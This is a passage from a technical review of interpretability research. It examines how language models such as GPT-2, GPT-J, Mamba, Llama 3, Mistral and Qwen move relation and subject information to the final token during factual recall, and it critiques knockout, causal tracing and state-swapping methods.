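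The problem should be smaller in the first few layers, which Ran-Milo and colleagues left out of their averages because sinks are weaker there. A relation effect confined to those layers is therefore more credible than one that extends through the middle layers, where the effect in GPT-J mostly disappeared once the first token was unblocked.

### How many layers to block

To check whether window width affected the peaks, Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers in both models. Wider windows did more damage, but the relation peak stayed in the early layers and the subject peak in the upper ones. In GPT-2 XL, however, blocking the relation words in a single layer caused no significant change, whichever layer was blocked.

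Comparing the effects of the widest windows, which span 21 layers, does little to show where the transfer happens in GPT-J. The model has 28 layers, so any two full windows of that width share at least 14. Narrow windows locate a transfer more precisely but can miss it altogether. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) also describe this trade-off in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*.

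Geva and colleagues take the exception in GPT-2 XL to mean that the model may process critical relation information in several layers. The final token might pick up the same information in several neighbouring layers, so blocking would cause damage only once the window covered them all. Or each layer might contribute a small part of what the final token needs, so the damage would grow steadily with the width of the window. The general finding that wider blocks hurt more is compatible with both explanations.

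In GPT-2 XL, the relation reaches the final token over several layers, and the relation peak marks the middle of a stretch of layers that the model can't do without as a group. Subject information may also cross in several layers, but its transfer seems more concentrated, because blocking the subject in a single layer still has a visible effect.

In relation-first prompts, blocking the relation for one layer also blocks the first token, which acts as an attention sink, yet the prediction survives. Disrupting the sink apparently does damage only when it lasts for several layers. A relation effect that needs a wide block could therefore come from relation information being transferred over several layers, from prolonged disruption of the sink, or from both. Distinguishing these explanations would require varying the block width while leaving the first token unblocked, but Geva and colleagues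 varied the block width and access to the first token separately.

### Relevance without blocking

The gradient analysis avoids the problem of rescaled weights, because it leaves the model's attention alone. With $f$ as the score of the predicted word before the softmax, the relevance of token $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$s_i^{\ell} = \frac{\left\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i^{\ell}} f \odot \mathbf{x}_i^{\ell} \right\rVert_2}{\sum_j \left\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_j^{\ell}} f \odot \mathbf{x}_j^{\ell} \right\rVert_2}$$

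Here $\odot$ multiplies the gradient and the hidden state coordinate by coordinate. The length of the resulting vector gives one number per token, and the division makes the numbers in each layer sum to one.

On this measure, the relation words lose relevance after the first few layers, while the subject stays relevant until roughly layer 32 in GPT-2 XL and layer 19 in GPT-J. The final token's share grows as the others shrink and reaches 100% by the last layer, because the model computes the prediction from that token's final state alone.

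The gradient analysis is the best support for an early relation stage because its result can't be a side effect of cutting off the attention sink. However, its scores are shares, so the relation's share could fall because the subject's contribution grows during enrichment, even if the relation words contribute as much as before. A falling share also doesn't show whether the information went straight to the final token or through the subject. The analysis suggests that the model stops using the relation words early, but arguing that their information ends up at the final token requires the knockout results.

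The GPT results firmly support a late dependence on the subject. It appears in both word orders, at every window width and with the first token open, and the gradients are consistent with it. The evidence that the relation words matter at an earlier depth is also fairly strong, but the evidence for the size and extent of their effect is much weaker. The original drop of 35% to 45% includes an unknown contribution from the first token, and in GPT-J little of the effect remains beyond the earliest layers when that contribution is excluded. A stricter test would use only relation-first prompts, leave the first token open, and remove the relation words' values without rescaling the other weights.

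## Smaller GPT-2 models, Llama 3, Mistral and Mamba under the same block

Mamba language models combine information across tokens without a softmax, so it is straightforward to remove a word's contribution without rescaling the other weights. Endy and colleagues ran the final-token block on Mamba models and on several transformers, the attention-based type of network that includes GPT-2 and GPT-J. They tested GPT-2 with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, three sizes of Mamba-1 (130 million to 2.8 billion), three of its successor Mamba-2 (130 million to 2.7 billion), and Falcon-Mamba, which has 7 billion parameters and uses the Mamba-1 design. An appendix adds three Llama 3 variants and two Mistral variants. The block covered a window of nine layers.

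Endy and colleagues used 672 CounterFact prompts that all the compared models complete correctly, so differences between models can't come from differences in the facts. But a fact every model gets right is probably well known or easy to guess, and guesses showed a much weaker order in GPT-2 XL. The researchers also ran four of the larger models, each on all the prompts it answers correctly, and the patterns barely changed.

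### Blocking a link in a model without attention

Mamba is a state-space model. Each layer goes through the text from left to right and keeps a running memory, which it updates at every token. For a single feature of the layer's input, with value $u_t$ at token $t$, the memory $\mathbf{s}_t$ and the output $y_t$ are

$$\mathbf{s}_t = A_t\,\mathbf{s}_{t-1} + B_t\,u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,\mathbf{s}_t$$

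$A_t$ determines how much of the old memory survives, $B_t$ how the new token enters it, and $C_t$ what the layer takes out. Substituting the first equation into itself, back to the start of the text, gives the output at position $r$ as a weighted sum over all the tokens up to that point:

$$y_r = \sum_{c \le r} \alpha_{rc}\,u_c, \qquad \alpha_{rc} = C_r \left(A_r A_{r-1} \cdots A_{c+1}\right) B_c$$

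The number $\alpha_{rc}$ acts as an attention weight. $C_r$ is like a query and $B_c$ like a key, and the product of the terms between them is the fading from token $c$ to token $r$. To cut the final token off from "France", the experimenter sets $\alpha_{Nc}$ to zero for each token $c$ in "France". In Mamba-2, the layer is mathematically a form of attention without the softmax, but the standard code never computes the table of weights, so Endy and colleagues rewrote the layer to compute it.

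These weights don't have to sum to one, so blocking "France" leaves the other contributions exactly as they were.

Features fade at different rates. If a feature keeps 95% of its memory at each token, 77% is left after five tokens, but if it keeps only 30%, less than 1% is left. Endy and colleagues sorted the features by this rate and blocked only some of them. When they cut the links from the subject to the final token, blocking the slowest-fading third did about as much damage as blocking everything, while blocking the fastest-fading third did almost none. In the smaller Mamba models, they found no such contrast for the relation words. This may be because the information has less distance to travel. In the Beats Music prompt, "owned" is right next to "by", so even a fast-fading feature could carry information from one to the other.

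### The subject pattern holds and the relation pattern doesn't

Blocking the subject hurts all the models most in the late-intermediate layers, roughly 70% of the way through in Mamba. This strongly supports the part of the original result about the subject. Rescaled attention weights can't be the cause in Mamba, because nothing gets rescaled.

The other links behave differently from one family to the next. The table gives what Endy and colleagues report for each.

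| Models | Relation words blocked | First token blocked | Final token's link to itself blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Large drop in very early layers, fading later | Large drop | Little effect |
| Mamba-1 | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | No strong effect | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise |
| Falcon-Mamba | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | No strong effect | Marked rise in later layers |
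| Mamba-2 | Drop in later layers, then a rise | No strong effect | No strong dependence |

In GPT-2, the final token needs its direct links to the relation words in earlier layers than its direct links to the subject, as Geva and colleagues found. The Mamba models depend significantly on the relation words only in later layers, so this order does not hold across architectures.

Part of the difference may come from the first token, which can act as an attention sink. Endy and colleagues used Geva and colleagues' code for GPT-2, so they may also have counted an opening "The" as part of the relation. But GPT-2 XL still showed an early relation effect when the first token wasn't blocked, so the attention sink probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

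### An earlier Mamba experiment with a different answer

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, had already tried to cut single links in Mamba-2.8b and decided that it didn't work. When they removed only the direct contribution of one token to another, the model could often still refer to the blocked token in copying and recall tasks. Before a Mamba layer updates its memory, a convolution blends each token's input with the inputs of the three tokens before it. At "by", this blend already contains "Music", "is" and "owned", and setting $\alpha_{Nc}$ to zero doesn't remove them.

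They therefore used a blunter method. Before the blending step, they replaced the chosen token's input with an average over 10,000 Wikipedia tokens, which stopped the token from passing any specific information to later positions through that layer. They did this in windows of ten layers for 700 facts from six relations, such as the city of a company's headquarters.

Blocking the non-subject words in the early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%. Blocking the subject lowered it in the early layers, where the model has to put together names that span several tokens, and again in layers 43 to 48 of 64. A patching experiment on the same model agrees with the second location. Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped the subject, for example Michael Jordan for Pelé, then restored the final token's original state at one layer at a time. This had a negligible effect up to layer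 46 and recovered the answer almost completely after that.

Apart from the early damage from assembling the name, this looks much more like the GPT order, in which the relation words matter early and the subject late. The two Mamba experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because they cut different connections. Sen Sharma and colleagues cut "owned" off from every later token, so their early drop could reflect relation information that moves into other words first. They say the experiment can't support strong claims about the final token in particular. Endy and colleagues cut only the link to the final token and left the convolution in place. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the relation can still reach the final token through the convolution in the first layers, and the block would then show no early effect.

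Endy and colleagues reply that their simpler method works in practice because it reproduces the transformer pattern. That is a fair argument for the subject, where they find the expected drop. It is weaker for the relation, where they find no early drop, because a leaky block would produce the same result. They list the convolution among the operations that treat each token independently, but it blends four neighbouring tokens. A better test would use prompts whose relation words all come more than three tokens before the end, though information could still travel further over several layers. For now, the Mamba results show that the final token doesn't need GPT-2's early direct link to the relation words, but it is still unclear whether relation information arrives later in Mamba.

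### Blocks that make the answer more likely

The rises in the table are strange, because cutting off information should make a correct answer less likely. The clearest case is Mamba-1. When Endy and colleagues cut the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. In individual prompts, they traced the rise to the last layer.

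Measuring relative change makes the rises look bigger than the drops. A relative change can't go below −100%, but an answer whose probability goes from 0.10 to 1 counts as a rise of 900%. A few prompts whose answers start with a low probability could therefore dominate an average.

Endy and colleagues don't explain the effect. Perhaps the last layer normally spreads probability over several candidates and the block prevents this. The model already ranks the correct answer first on every prompt in the sample, so anything that made it more confident in its first choice would push the correct answer's probability towards 1. One could check this by running the same block on prompts that the model gets wrong. If the probabilities of the wrong answers also jump to nearly 1, the block changes confidence and has little to do with facts. Endy and colleagues seem to have a similar idea when they suggest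 that adjusting Mamba's final layer might change its output distribution without reducing factual accuracy.

This matters for the timing question because Mamba's late relation drop is right next to the rise. If blocks near the output change confidence in general, some of the drop may be unrelated to the relation.

### What carries over to Llama 3 and Mistral

Endy and colleagues added Llama 3 and Mistral to test whether the differences between GPT-2 and Mamba come from the architecture. They report that the transformers share a consistent pattern, distinct from Mamba's. In this pattern, subject information is critical in the late-intermediate layers, the final token's attention to itself matters little, and nearly all the models have a first-position bias, strongest in the final layers.

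Early dependence on the relation words is not on that list, although it is one of the main differences between GPT-2 and Mamba in the rest of their paper. Their conclusions about Llama 3 and Mistral therefore extend the late subject effect to two more model families, but do not show that relation information arrives early in those models. Citing the shared transformer pattern as a replication of "relation first, subject second" would be a mistake.

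The relation curve may also be harder to interpret in these models than in GPT-2. In Llama 3 and Mistral, a special start token normally precedes the prompt and tends to be the attention sink. Geva and colleagues' rule would count this token as relation even when the prompt opens with the subject. *Paths Not Taken* avoided this by blocking only the words that express the relation, and found that the damage from blocking the relation and from blocking the subject occurred in layers 10 to 20, with no clear gap between the two.

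The finding about the final token's attention to itself is also relevant to GPT-2. Blocking this attention in GPT-2 XL sharply reduced the share of prompts with an extraction event, but perhaps only because the count of these events is easily disrupted. This explanation is more plausible if the same kind of block hardly changes the answer's probability.

### Nine layers in a shallow model and in a deep one

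A window of nine layers covers 37.5% of a model with 24 layers and much less of a deeper one.

| Model | Layers | Share blocked by nine layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355 million | 24 | 37.5% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 36 | 25% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 48 | 19% |
| Mamba-1, 130 million | 24 | 37.5% |
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion | 64 | 14% |

The smallest models lost much more of the answer's probability than the larger ones. But as the table shows, the experimenters also blocked two or three times as large a share of the network in the smallest models, so the greater loss alone doesn't show that small models have fewer alternative routes for information. Endy and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend smaller windows for smaller models. When they repeated the experiment with windows from 1 to 15 layers, the small models behaved more like the large ones with narrower windows.

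The window's width also limits how precisely anyone can say "early" or "late". Endy and colleagues plot each result at the first layer of its window, whereas Geva and colleagues plot it at the middle. A drop at the left edge of a curve for the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 thus comes from blocking layers 1 to 9, more than a third of the model. Switching conventions shifts the curve by four layers, a sixth of that model's depth. The order of peaks within a model stays the same, but the shift can mislead a reader who compares peak depths between the two papers.

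A fairer comparison would block the same share of layers in every model. About 19% would be four or five layers out of 24, seven out of 36, nine out of 48 and twelve out of 64. Some differences would remain, because blocking 19% of the layers in a deeper model removes more separate attention steps.

Endy and colleagues blocked only the first token, the attention sink, in a few example prompts to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The damage was barely detectable with a window of one layer and grew as the window widened. The relation effect in that model followed the same pattern, so varying the window width alone can't distinguish the two effects.

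### Models above 10 billion parameters

Several studies have applied some form of knockout to larger models, but they cut other links. Choe and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, but their cuts at the last subject token don't show when information reaches the final token.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step questions in models up to LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers and is the largest model covered here. An example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They blocked the final token's attention to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers and checked whether the answer changed. They also looked for Lennon in the final token's state and in the updates to it, partly by inserting that state into another prompt and having the model describe it.

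In LLaMA 3 70B, at least one of these methods detected information passing from "Imagine" to "is" in 90% of the questions the model answered correctly. The first detection came at layer 29 on average, a little over a third of the way through the model. In LLaMA 3 8B, it came at layer 10 of 32, a similar relative depth. These averages combine blocking with two kinds of decoding, so they aren't knockout peaks and can't be compared with the GPT-2 curves. The window problem also recurs in the opposite direction, because a seven-layer window covers 22% of the layers in the 8B model but under 9% in the 70B model.

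Biran and colleagues never blocked "spouse of" or "performer of", and they acknowledge that their account leaves out the role of the relations. Their experiment shows that subject-side information still moves to the final token in a 70-billion-parameter model, but not whether the relation got there first.

Recent work has mostly used smaller models. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used knockout on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but blocked attention to a date in the prompt. Llama-3-8B appears to be the largest model in which anyone has compared when relation and subject information reach the final token. Agarwal made that comparison by swapping states between prompts and didn't block attention. The missing experiment at 70 billion parameters would be a fairly small addition to what Biran and colleagues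 did. It would add a second block, on the relation words, with a window wide enough for 80 layers.

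## Mistral 7B: corrupting the prompt and restoring the final token

Blocking attention shows which words the final token depends on, but not what its state contains at a given layer. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied those contents with causal tracing on the 32-layer Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also ran it with noise on the relation words, whereas Meng and colleagues put noise only on the subject.

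They used about 3,500 subject-answer pairs from 22 relations and kept only facts that the model completes correctly. Their template was "Given [subject], the [relation] of this one is", usually with a category word in place of "one", as in "Given France, the capital of this country is". The subject always comes before the relation. The relations vary widely in size. The languages people speak and the countries of landmarks make up about two fifths of the pairs, while Pokémon evolutions make up only eight pairs.

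### Noise on one half of the prompt

Each noisy run has noise on either the subject or the relation. As in the original method, the experimenters restore a single clean state and measure how much probability the answer regains, which they call the mediating effect of that state:

$$\mathrm{ME}(s) = P_o^{\text{restore}}(s^*, r) - P_o(s^*, r), \qquad \mathrm{ME}(r) = P_o^{\text{restore}}(s, r^*) - P_o(s, r^*)$$

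Here $s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation and $o$ the answer, and the asterisk marks the part with noise.

As an invented example, suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 on the clean prompt, 0.05 with noise on "France" and 0.10 with noise on "capital". Suppose also that the clean state of "is" at layer 10 contains the relation but nothing about France. Restoring this state in the run with noise on "capital" lets the later layers combine the relation with an intact "France". The probability of "Paris" might then rise to 0.50, so $\mathrm{ME}(r)$ is 0.40. Restoring it in the run with noise on "France" adds no information about the subject, and the later layers can attend only to a damaged "France". The probability stays at 0.05, so $\mathrm{ME}(s)$ is zero.

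Restoring the final token's state changes nothing before the first layer and recovers everything after the last, so both effects must rise somewhere in between. Only the depth at which each one rises is informative.

The method has a clear advantage over knockout here because it avoids the first-token problem that made the relation result in GPT-J hard to interpret. The final token can still attend to the attention sink, and the first word, "Given", belongs to neither the subject nor the relation.

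### Three stages in Mistral, and a shorter gap in Llama 2

Wang and colleagues averaged the effects at the final token over all relations and divided the layers, numbered from 0, into three stages. They also traced Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers as well.

| Effect of restoring the final token's state | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | Layers 0–3 | Layers 0–8 |
| Relation only | Layers 4–15 | Layers 9–15 |
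| Relation and subject | Layers 16–31 | Layers 16–31 |

The relation effect starts before the subject effect in both models, by twelve layers in Mistral and seven in Llama 2. The subject effect begins at layer 16 in both, so the gap differs only because the relation effect starts earlier in Mistral. In the knockout results, the subject's timing also varied less than the relation's.

The boundaries between stages are approximate. Wang and colleagues put layer 16 in the third stage when describing the curves, but in the second when applying the logit lens to the final token. The lens results are believable for the three prompts they show. At layer 7 of the France prompt, "city" and "cities" appear among mostly unrelated words. At layer 16, the list includes "city", "Capital" and "London" but not "Paris", which is at the top by layer 27. For a prompt about Roberto Clemente's sport, football,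 basketball, tennis and cricket appear at layer 16, and baseball only at layer 27. This is roughly what one would expect if the state contained the kind of answer but not yet the subject. The banana prompt fits less well because "yellow" is already first at layer 16, though it may just be a good default guess for the colour of a food.

The word "only" in "relation only" is the least certain part of the description, because Wang and colleagues measure recovery in probability, which Heimersheim and Nanda warn can make gradual changes look sudden. Adding 2 to the answer's score before the softmax raises a probability of 30% to 76%, but raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%. Subject information could therefore build up at the final token through layers 4 to 15 with little effect on the measured recovery. Using probability also weakens the comparison between the curves. If noise on the subject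 lowers the answer's probability more than noise on the relation does, the subject curve will lag even if both kinds of information arrive together. The difference in score between the right answer and a wrong one would be a safer measure.

### When information arrives and when the model attends to it

Restoring a clean state tests whether that state is sufficient to recover the answer, given everything else in the noisy run. If restoring the final token's clean state at layer 6 recovers "Paris" after noise is added to "capital", then usable relation information had reached the final token by layer 6. The information could have arrived at layer 2 and become usable later. It could also have come through "country" rather than directly from "capital", because a restored state includes the effects of all the clean run's computation in earlier layers that fed into it.

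The method also can't show when the model stops attending to the relation words. Layers 11 to 20 might still use information from "capital" in an ordinary run, even though the state at layer 10 is enough to recover much of the answer. A knockout in those layers would test this, but Wang and colleagues didn't run one. A flat subject curve also doesn't mean that the final token receives nothing from "France" in those layers. It might have received the information that the subject is a European country, which isn't enough to favour "Paris" over "Madrid".

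From layer 16 on, the results are also ambiguous because the final token's state may already contain the answer, "Paris". Restoring such a state helps whichever half of the prompt the noise corrupted, so both effects can be large even if the state doesn't contain the subject and the relation separately. The subject curve may therefore show when the answer arrives.

### Moving the state into another prompt

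Noise is an unusual input for a language model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports that in GPT-2 XL, the well-known peak at the last subject token was two to five times as high with noise as with a different real subject. This makes it useful that Wang and colleagues also tested the stages with real prompts on both sides of the patch.

The researchers took final-token states from a donor prompt, such as "Given milk, the color of this food is", and put them into a receiving prompt with a different subject and relation, such as "Given blueberry, the taste of this food is". The model should answer "blue" if only the relation transfers, and "white" if the subject, milk, transfers too. They did this for ten relations, replacing the final token's state at every layer up to an end layer, which they raised one layer at a time. This table numbers layers from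 1, so its layer 17 is layer 16 in the description of the stages.

| Last transplanted layer | Capitals: donor's relation applied to receiving subject | Capitals: donor's own answer | All ten relations: donor's relation applied to receiving subject | All ten relations: donor's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 7.5% | 0% | 2.1–8.3% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% | 82.3–91.3% | 2.9–8.5% |
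| 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% | 2.4–6.3% | 87.3–97.5% |

The order matches the causal tracing and is consistent across relations. In a range of layers, the final token's state determines which property the model names, while the rest of the prompt determines the subject. Some of the successes in the last row may be accidental. For currencies, the two figures add up to more than 100%, which can happen if the donor and receiving countries share an answer, such as the euro.

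Replacing the final token's state at every layer up to the end point should have the same effect on the next word as Agarwal's swaps of the state at a single layer. The token's lower states can influence that prediction only through its higher states, which the transplant overwrites up to the end point, and no later token exists yet to attend to the lower ones. The extra replacements would matter only once the model generated a second token.

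Causal tracing finds a relation effect from the fifth layer (layer 4), but transplants that end at the fifth to eighth layers rarely succeed, so reliable control comes several layers after the first measurable effect. This is partly because a transplant succeeds only if the target becomes the model's top answer, whereas any recovered probability counts as a mediating effect in causal tracing. Later layers can also attend to "taste", which is intact in the receiving prompt, and override an early "color". In the noisy run, the original relation words are too damaged to interfere.

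Wang and colleagues also inserted relation states into prompts that contained no relation, such as "Given France,". For most relations, both Mistral and Llama 2 then answered nearly as accurately as with the full question, although they did worse on harder ones such as the constellation of a star or the CEO of a company. Accuracy was fairly stable across different subjects in the donor prompt. This is good evidence that states from the middle range hold a relation the model can apply to new subjects, but it doesn't show more precisely when the relation arrives.

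### Relation-first prompts and grammatical questions

The main template puts the subject first. With two templates that put the relation first, "Tell me that the [relation] of [subject] is" and "If I want to know the [relation] of [subject], the answer is", the relation effect still appeared before the subject effect, but the gap was much less obvious. Wang and colleagues suspect a bias in how the model attends to different positions.

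Another possible explanation is the corruption itself. In "Given France, the capital of this country is", noise on "capital" can't affect the state at "France", because "France" comes earlier. The subject information is therefore still clean when the relation is restored at the final token. When the relation comes first, the same noise spreads into the state at "France", and restoring the final token doesn't repair that state. The relation effect could then rise at a later layer even if the relation reaches the final token at the same depth as in the subject-first template. The subject-first template therefore makes it easier to see a long relation-only stage, so the twelve layers in Mistral shouldn't be taken as typical.

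Rewording a prompt can also change the layer that causal tracing identifies for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tried a few rephrasings in GPT-2 XL. The method traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third version. These are single examples and concern where the model stores a fact, but a shift of eight layers is a good reason not to rely heavily on a single boundary.

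Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, returned to Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B with both word orders and stronger noise, at five times the usual spread of the token vectors instead of the three times used by Meng and colleagues. They also added a condition with noise on both the subject and the relation. The final token's state then has to contain enough information to produce the answer by itself, because the rest of the prompt can supply neither the subject nor the relation. The only states that passed this test were at the final token in the middle to late layers, which Wang and Xu identify as layers 15 to 31. This fits a subject effect from layer 16 and supports the idea that the answer itself is arriving there.

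They report that nearly all the states with a high relation score are at the relation words, mostly in layers 0 to 10, in either word order. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because restoring the final token after the last layer must undo any damage, so its late states should score highly too. Either they sorted the final token's scores separately or their summary oversimplifies. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports the opposite for GPT-2 XL, with the strongest relation effect at the last relation token, although that token is also the final one in its prompts. None of this undermines the 2024 curves, but the follow-up doesn't confirm the early relation stage they show at the final token.

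Wang and colleagues report the clearest exception. For grammatical questions, such as the past tense of a verb or the comparative of an adjective, the order reverses. The subject strongly affects the final token from the first layer, while the relation's effect builds up gradually. They speculate that such tasks only apply fixed rules and don't need many layers to work out what the word means. It may also matter that the answer often looks like the subject. A state that contains "walk" but no relation could already make "walked" more likely, whereas "France" needs a good deal of processing before it yields "Paris". In Agarwal's swaps, which also cover past tenses and comparatives, the relation still comes first on average, so the reversal may depend on the method as well as the kind of question.

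## Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2: swapping the final token's state between prompts

In Mistral 7B, the relation affected the final token twelve layers before the subject did, but Wang and colleagues found a much less obvious gap when the relation came first in the prompt. In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Agarwal used only relation-first prompts and swapped states between real prompts, without adding noise. The gap was clear in all four models tested: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2.

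Every prompt gives the relation, then the subject, then "is", as in "The capital of France is". The eight families of prompts are capitals and official languages (33 cases each), plurals (27), past tenses and present participles (21 each), and opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols (12 each). Five of the eight ask about word forms or meanings, as in "The past tense of walk is", so the subject is often a verb or an adjective and the answer often isn't a fact about the world.

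### Three swaps with France and Japan

In each test, Agarwal takes the final token's state from a donor prompt, puts it into the receiving prompt at the same layer, and checks the model's answer. The receiving prompt is always "The capital of France is".

| Test | Donor prompt asks for | Answer that counts as transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Relation transfer | Official language of France | "French" |
| Entity transfer | Capital of Japan | "Tokyo" |
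| Conflict | Official language of Japan | "French" for the relation, "Japanese" for the entity |

In the relation test, both prompts are about France. If the model outputs "French", the donor's state has changed which property of France the model outputs. In the entity test, both prompts are about capitals, so "Tokyo" means the donor's state has changed which country's capital the model outputs.

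A state that contained only the donor's finished answer would pass either test, because the target output ("French" in the relation test, "Tokyo" in the entity test) is also the donor's own answer. Both swaps should therefore succeed once the donor's final token contains its answer. Only the layers where one swap succeeds and the other fails can show whether relation or subject information arrives first.

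The conflict test pairs its prompts the way Wang and colleagues did in their transplants. Because "French" is the answer to neither prompt, this pairing rules out the alternative explanation for the relation.

### Onset layers and the choice of threshold

Agarwal reduces each curve to an onset layer. With $T(\ell)$ as the share of successful swaps at layer $\ell$ and $\tau$ as a chosen threshold, the onset is

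$$\ell_{\text{onset}} = \min\{\ell : T(\ell) > \tau \ \text{ and } \ T(\ell+2) > \tau\}$$

The second condition prevents a single unusual layer from counting as the onset. It uses $\ell+2$ because Agarwal tested every other layer. These are the onsets at the main threshold of 0.4:

| Model | Layers in model | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap in layers | Gap as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
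| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 44% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 31% |

The gaps of 10 to 16 are differences between layer numbers, although Agarwal describes them as "tested layers". Layers 6 and 18, for example, are twelve layers apart but only six tested layers apart. Because the tests skipped layers, a true onset could be one layer earlier than reported, but this hardly matters for gaps this large.

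The threshold matters much more. Agarwal repeated the calculation at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but the relation came first in all 16 combinations of model and threshold. Each cell below gives the relation onset, the entity onset and, in brackets, the gap between them.

| Model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6, 16 (10) | 6, 18 (12) | 6, 18 (12) | 14, 18 (4) |
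| Llama-3-8B | 4, 18 (14) | 6, 20 (14) | 10, 20 (10) | 14, 20 (6) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12, 32 (20) | 14, 32 (18) | 16, 32 (16) | 22, 32 (10) |
| Phi-2 | 8, 22 (14) | 12, 24 (12) | 14, 24 (10) | 18, 24 (6) |

Changing the threshold moves the entity onset by at most two layers but the relation onset by eight to ten, so entity transfer begins abruptly while relation transfer builds up over many layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the relation onset from layer 6 to layer 14 and cuts the gap from twelve layers to four. The finding that relation transfer begins first is solid, but the size of the gap depends on the threshold.

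Averaging may explain part of the slow rise. The relation curve is an equally weighted average over six pairs of relations, and the entity curve is one over the eight families. Only countries, verbs and adjectives have two families each, so the six pairs presumably come from swapping between those two families in both directions. If three pairs switched at layer 6 and the other three at layer 14, the average would stay near 0.5 between those layers and produce roughly the jump seen in Llama-3.2-3B. Measuring each pair's onset separately would test this. Plurals and chemical symbols would also count only towards the entity curve, so the two onsets would describe slightly different sets of prompts.

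Wang and colleagues found the reverse order for grammatical questions in Mistral. The same arithmetic makes a general reversal for such questions unlikely, at least in these four models. If countries make up two of the six pairs, they alone can raise the relation average to at most 33%. The average exceeds 40% in layers where entity transfer is still near zero, so some verb or adjective prompts must also show relation transfer before entity transfer.

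### French, Japanese and the missing Tokyo

When the donor differs in both relation and subject, early swaps leave the answer at "Paris", swaps in the middle layers mostly give "French", and late swaps mostly give "Japanese". The table uses these three answers as labels for the corresponding outcomes in all the families. The crossover is the layer where the donor's answer starts to prevail. The two percentages come from a separate control at the layer where "French" peaks.

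| Model | Peak of "French" | "French" at that layer | "Japanese" at that layer | Crossover | Peak of "Japanese" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 81.8% | 3.8% | 18 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 78.8% | 0% | 18 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 | 81.1% | 0% | 32 | 34 |
| Phi-2 | 20 | 86.4% | 11.4% | 24 | 28 |

Swapping the final token's state between prompts provides the strongest evidence in the paper. At the peak layer, the donor prompt's relation combines with the receiving prompt's subject in about four out of five cases, so the swapped state can't simply contain the donor's answer. The two peaks are 8 to 12 layers apart, and that distance doesn't depend on a threshold.

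The percentages come from what Agarwal calls a wrong-entity control. It puts the state of language(Japan) into capital(France), exactly as the conflict test does, so the two should peak at the same layers. Agarwal nevertheless treats the match as convergent evidence. The control is useful because it closes the loophole in the relation test.

In the other controls, random vectors in place of the donor's state produced "French" or "Japanese" outcomes in at most 0.8% of cases. Putting a prompt's own state back left the answer unchanged at least 99.2% of the time, so the swapping procedure itself does no harm. States from unrelated donors produced the relation outcome in at most 3% of cases, so disturbing the final token is not enough to produce "French". In late layers, however, the model gave the unrelated donor's answer in up to 92% to 97% of cases. Almost any donor therefore produces a late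 "entity win" once its answer is settled.

In the conflict test, the answer "Japanese" depends on the donor's relation as well as its subject. If only the subject had transferred, the model would combine Japan with "capital of" and answer "Tokyo", but Agarwal has no separate category for that outcome. If the subject took effect before the relation, the results would therefore show mainly a run of unclassified answers. In the entity test, where the donor also asks for a capital, Agarwal does count "Tokyo" answers and finds almost none before the late layers. So the missing category probably doesn't hide a subject-first stage, but "Tokyo" answers would have been easy to count in the conflict test too.

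Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tracked all four combinations of word and output language in a translation task. They took the final token's state from a prompt that translates "book" from German into Italian and put it into one that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. They averaged the results over 200 such pairs in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Swaps up to layer 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Swaps from layer 12 changed it to "lemon" in Italian, and swaps from about layer 16 changed it to "book" in Italian. "Book" in Chinese was never the dominant answer.

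That experiment also helps address the limitation of fixed word order in Agarwal's prompts. In the last line of a translation prompt, the word to translate comes before the name of the output language, yet swapping the final token's state still changes the output language at an earlier layer than it changes the word being translated. This isn't a pure test of subject-first prompts, because five worked examples earlier in the prompt already show the output language.

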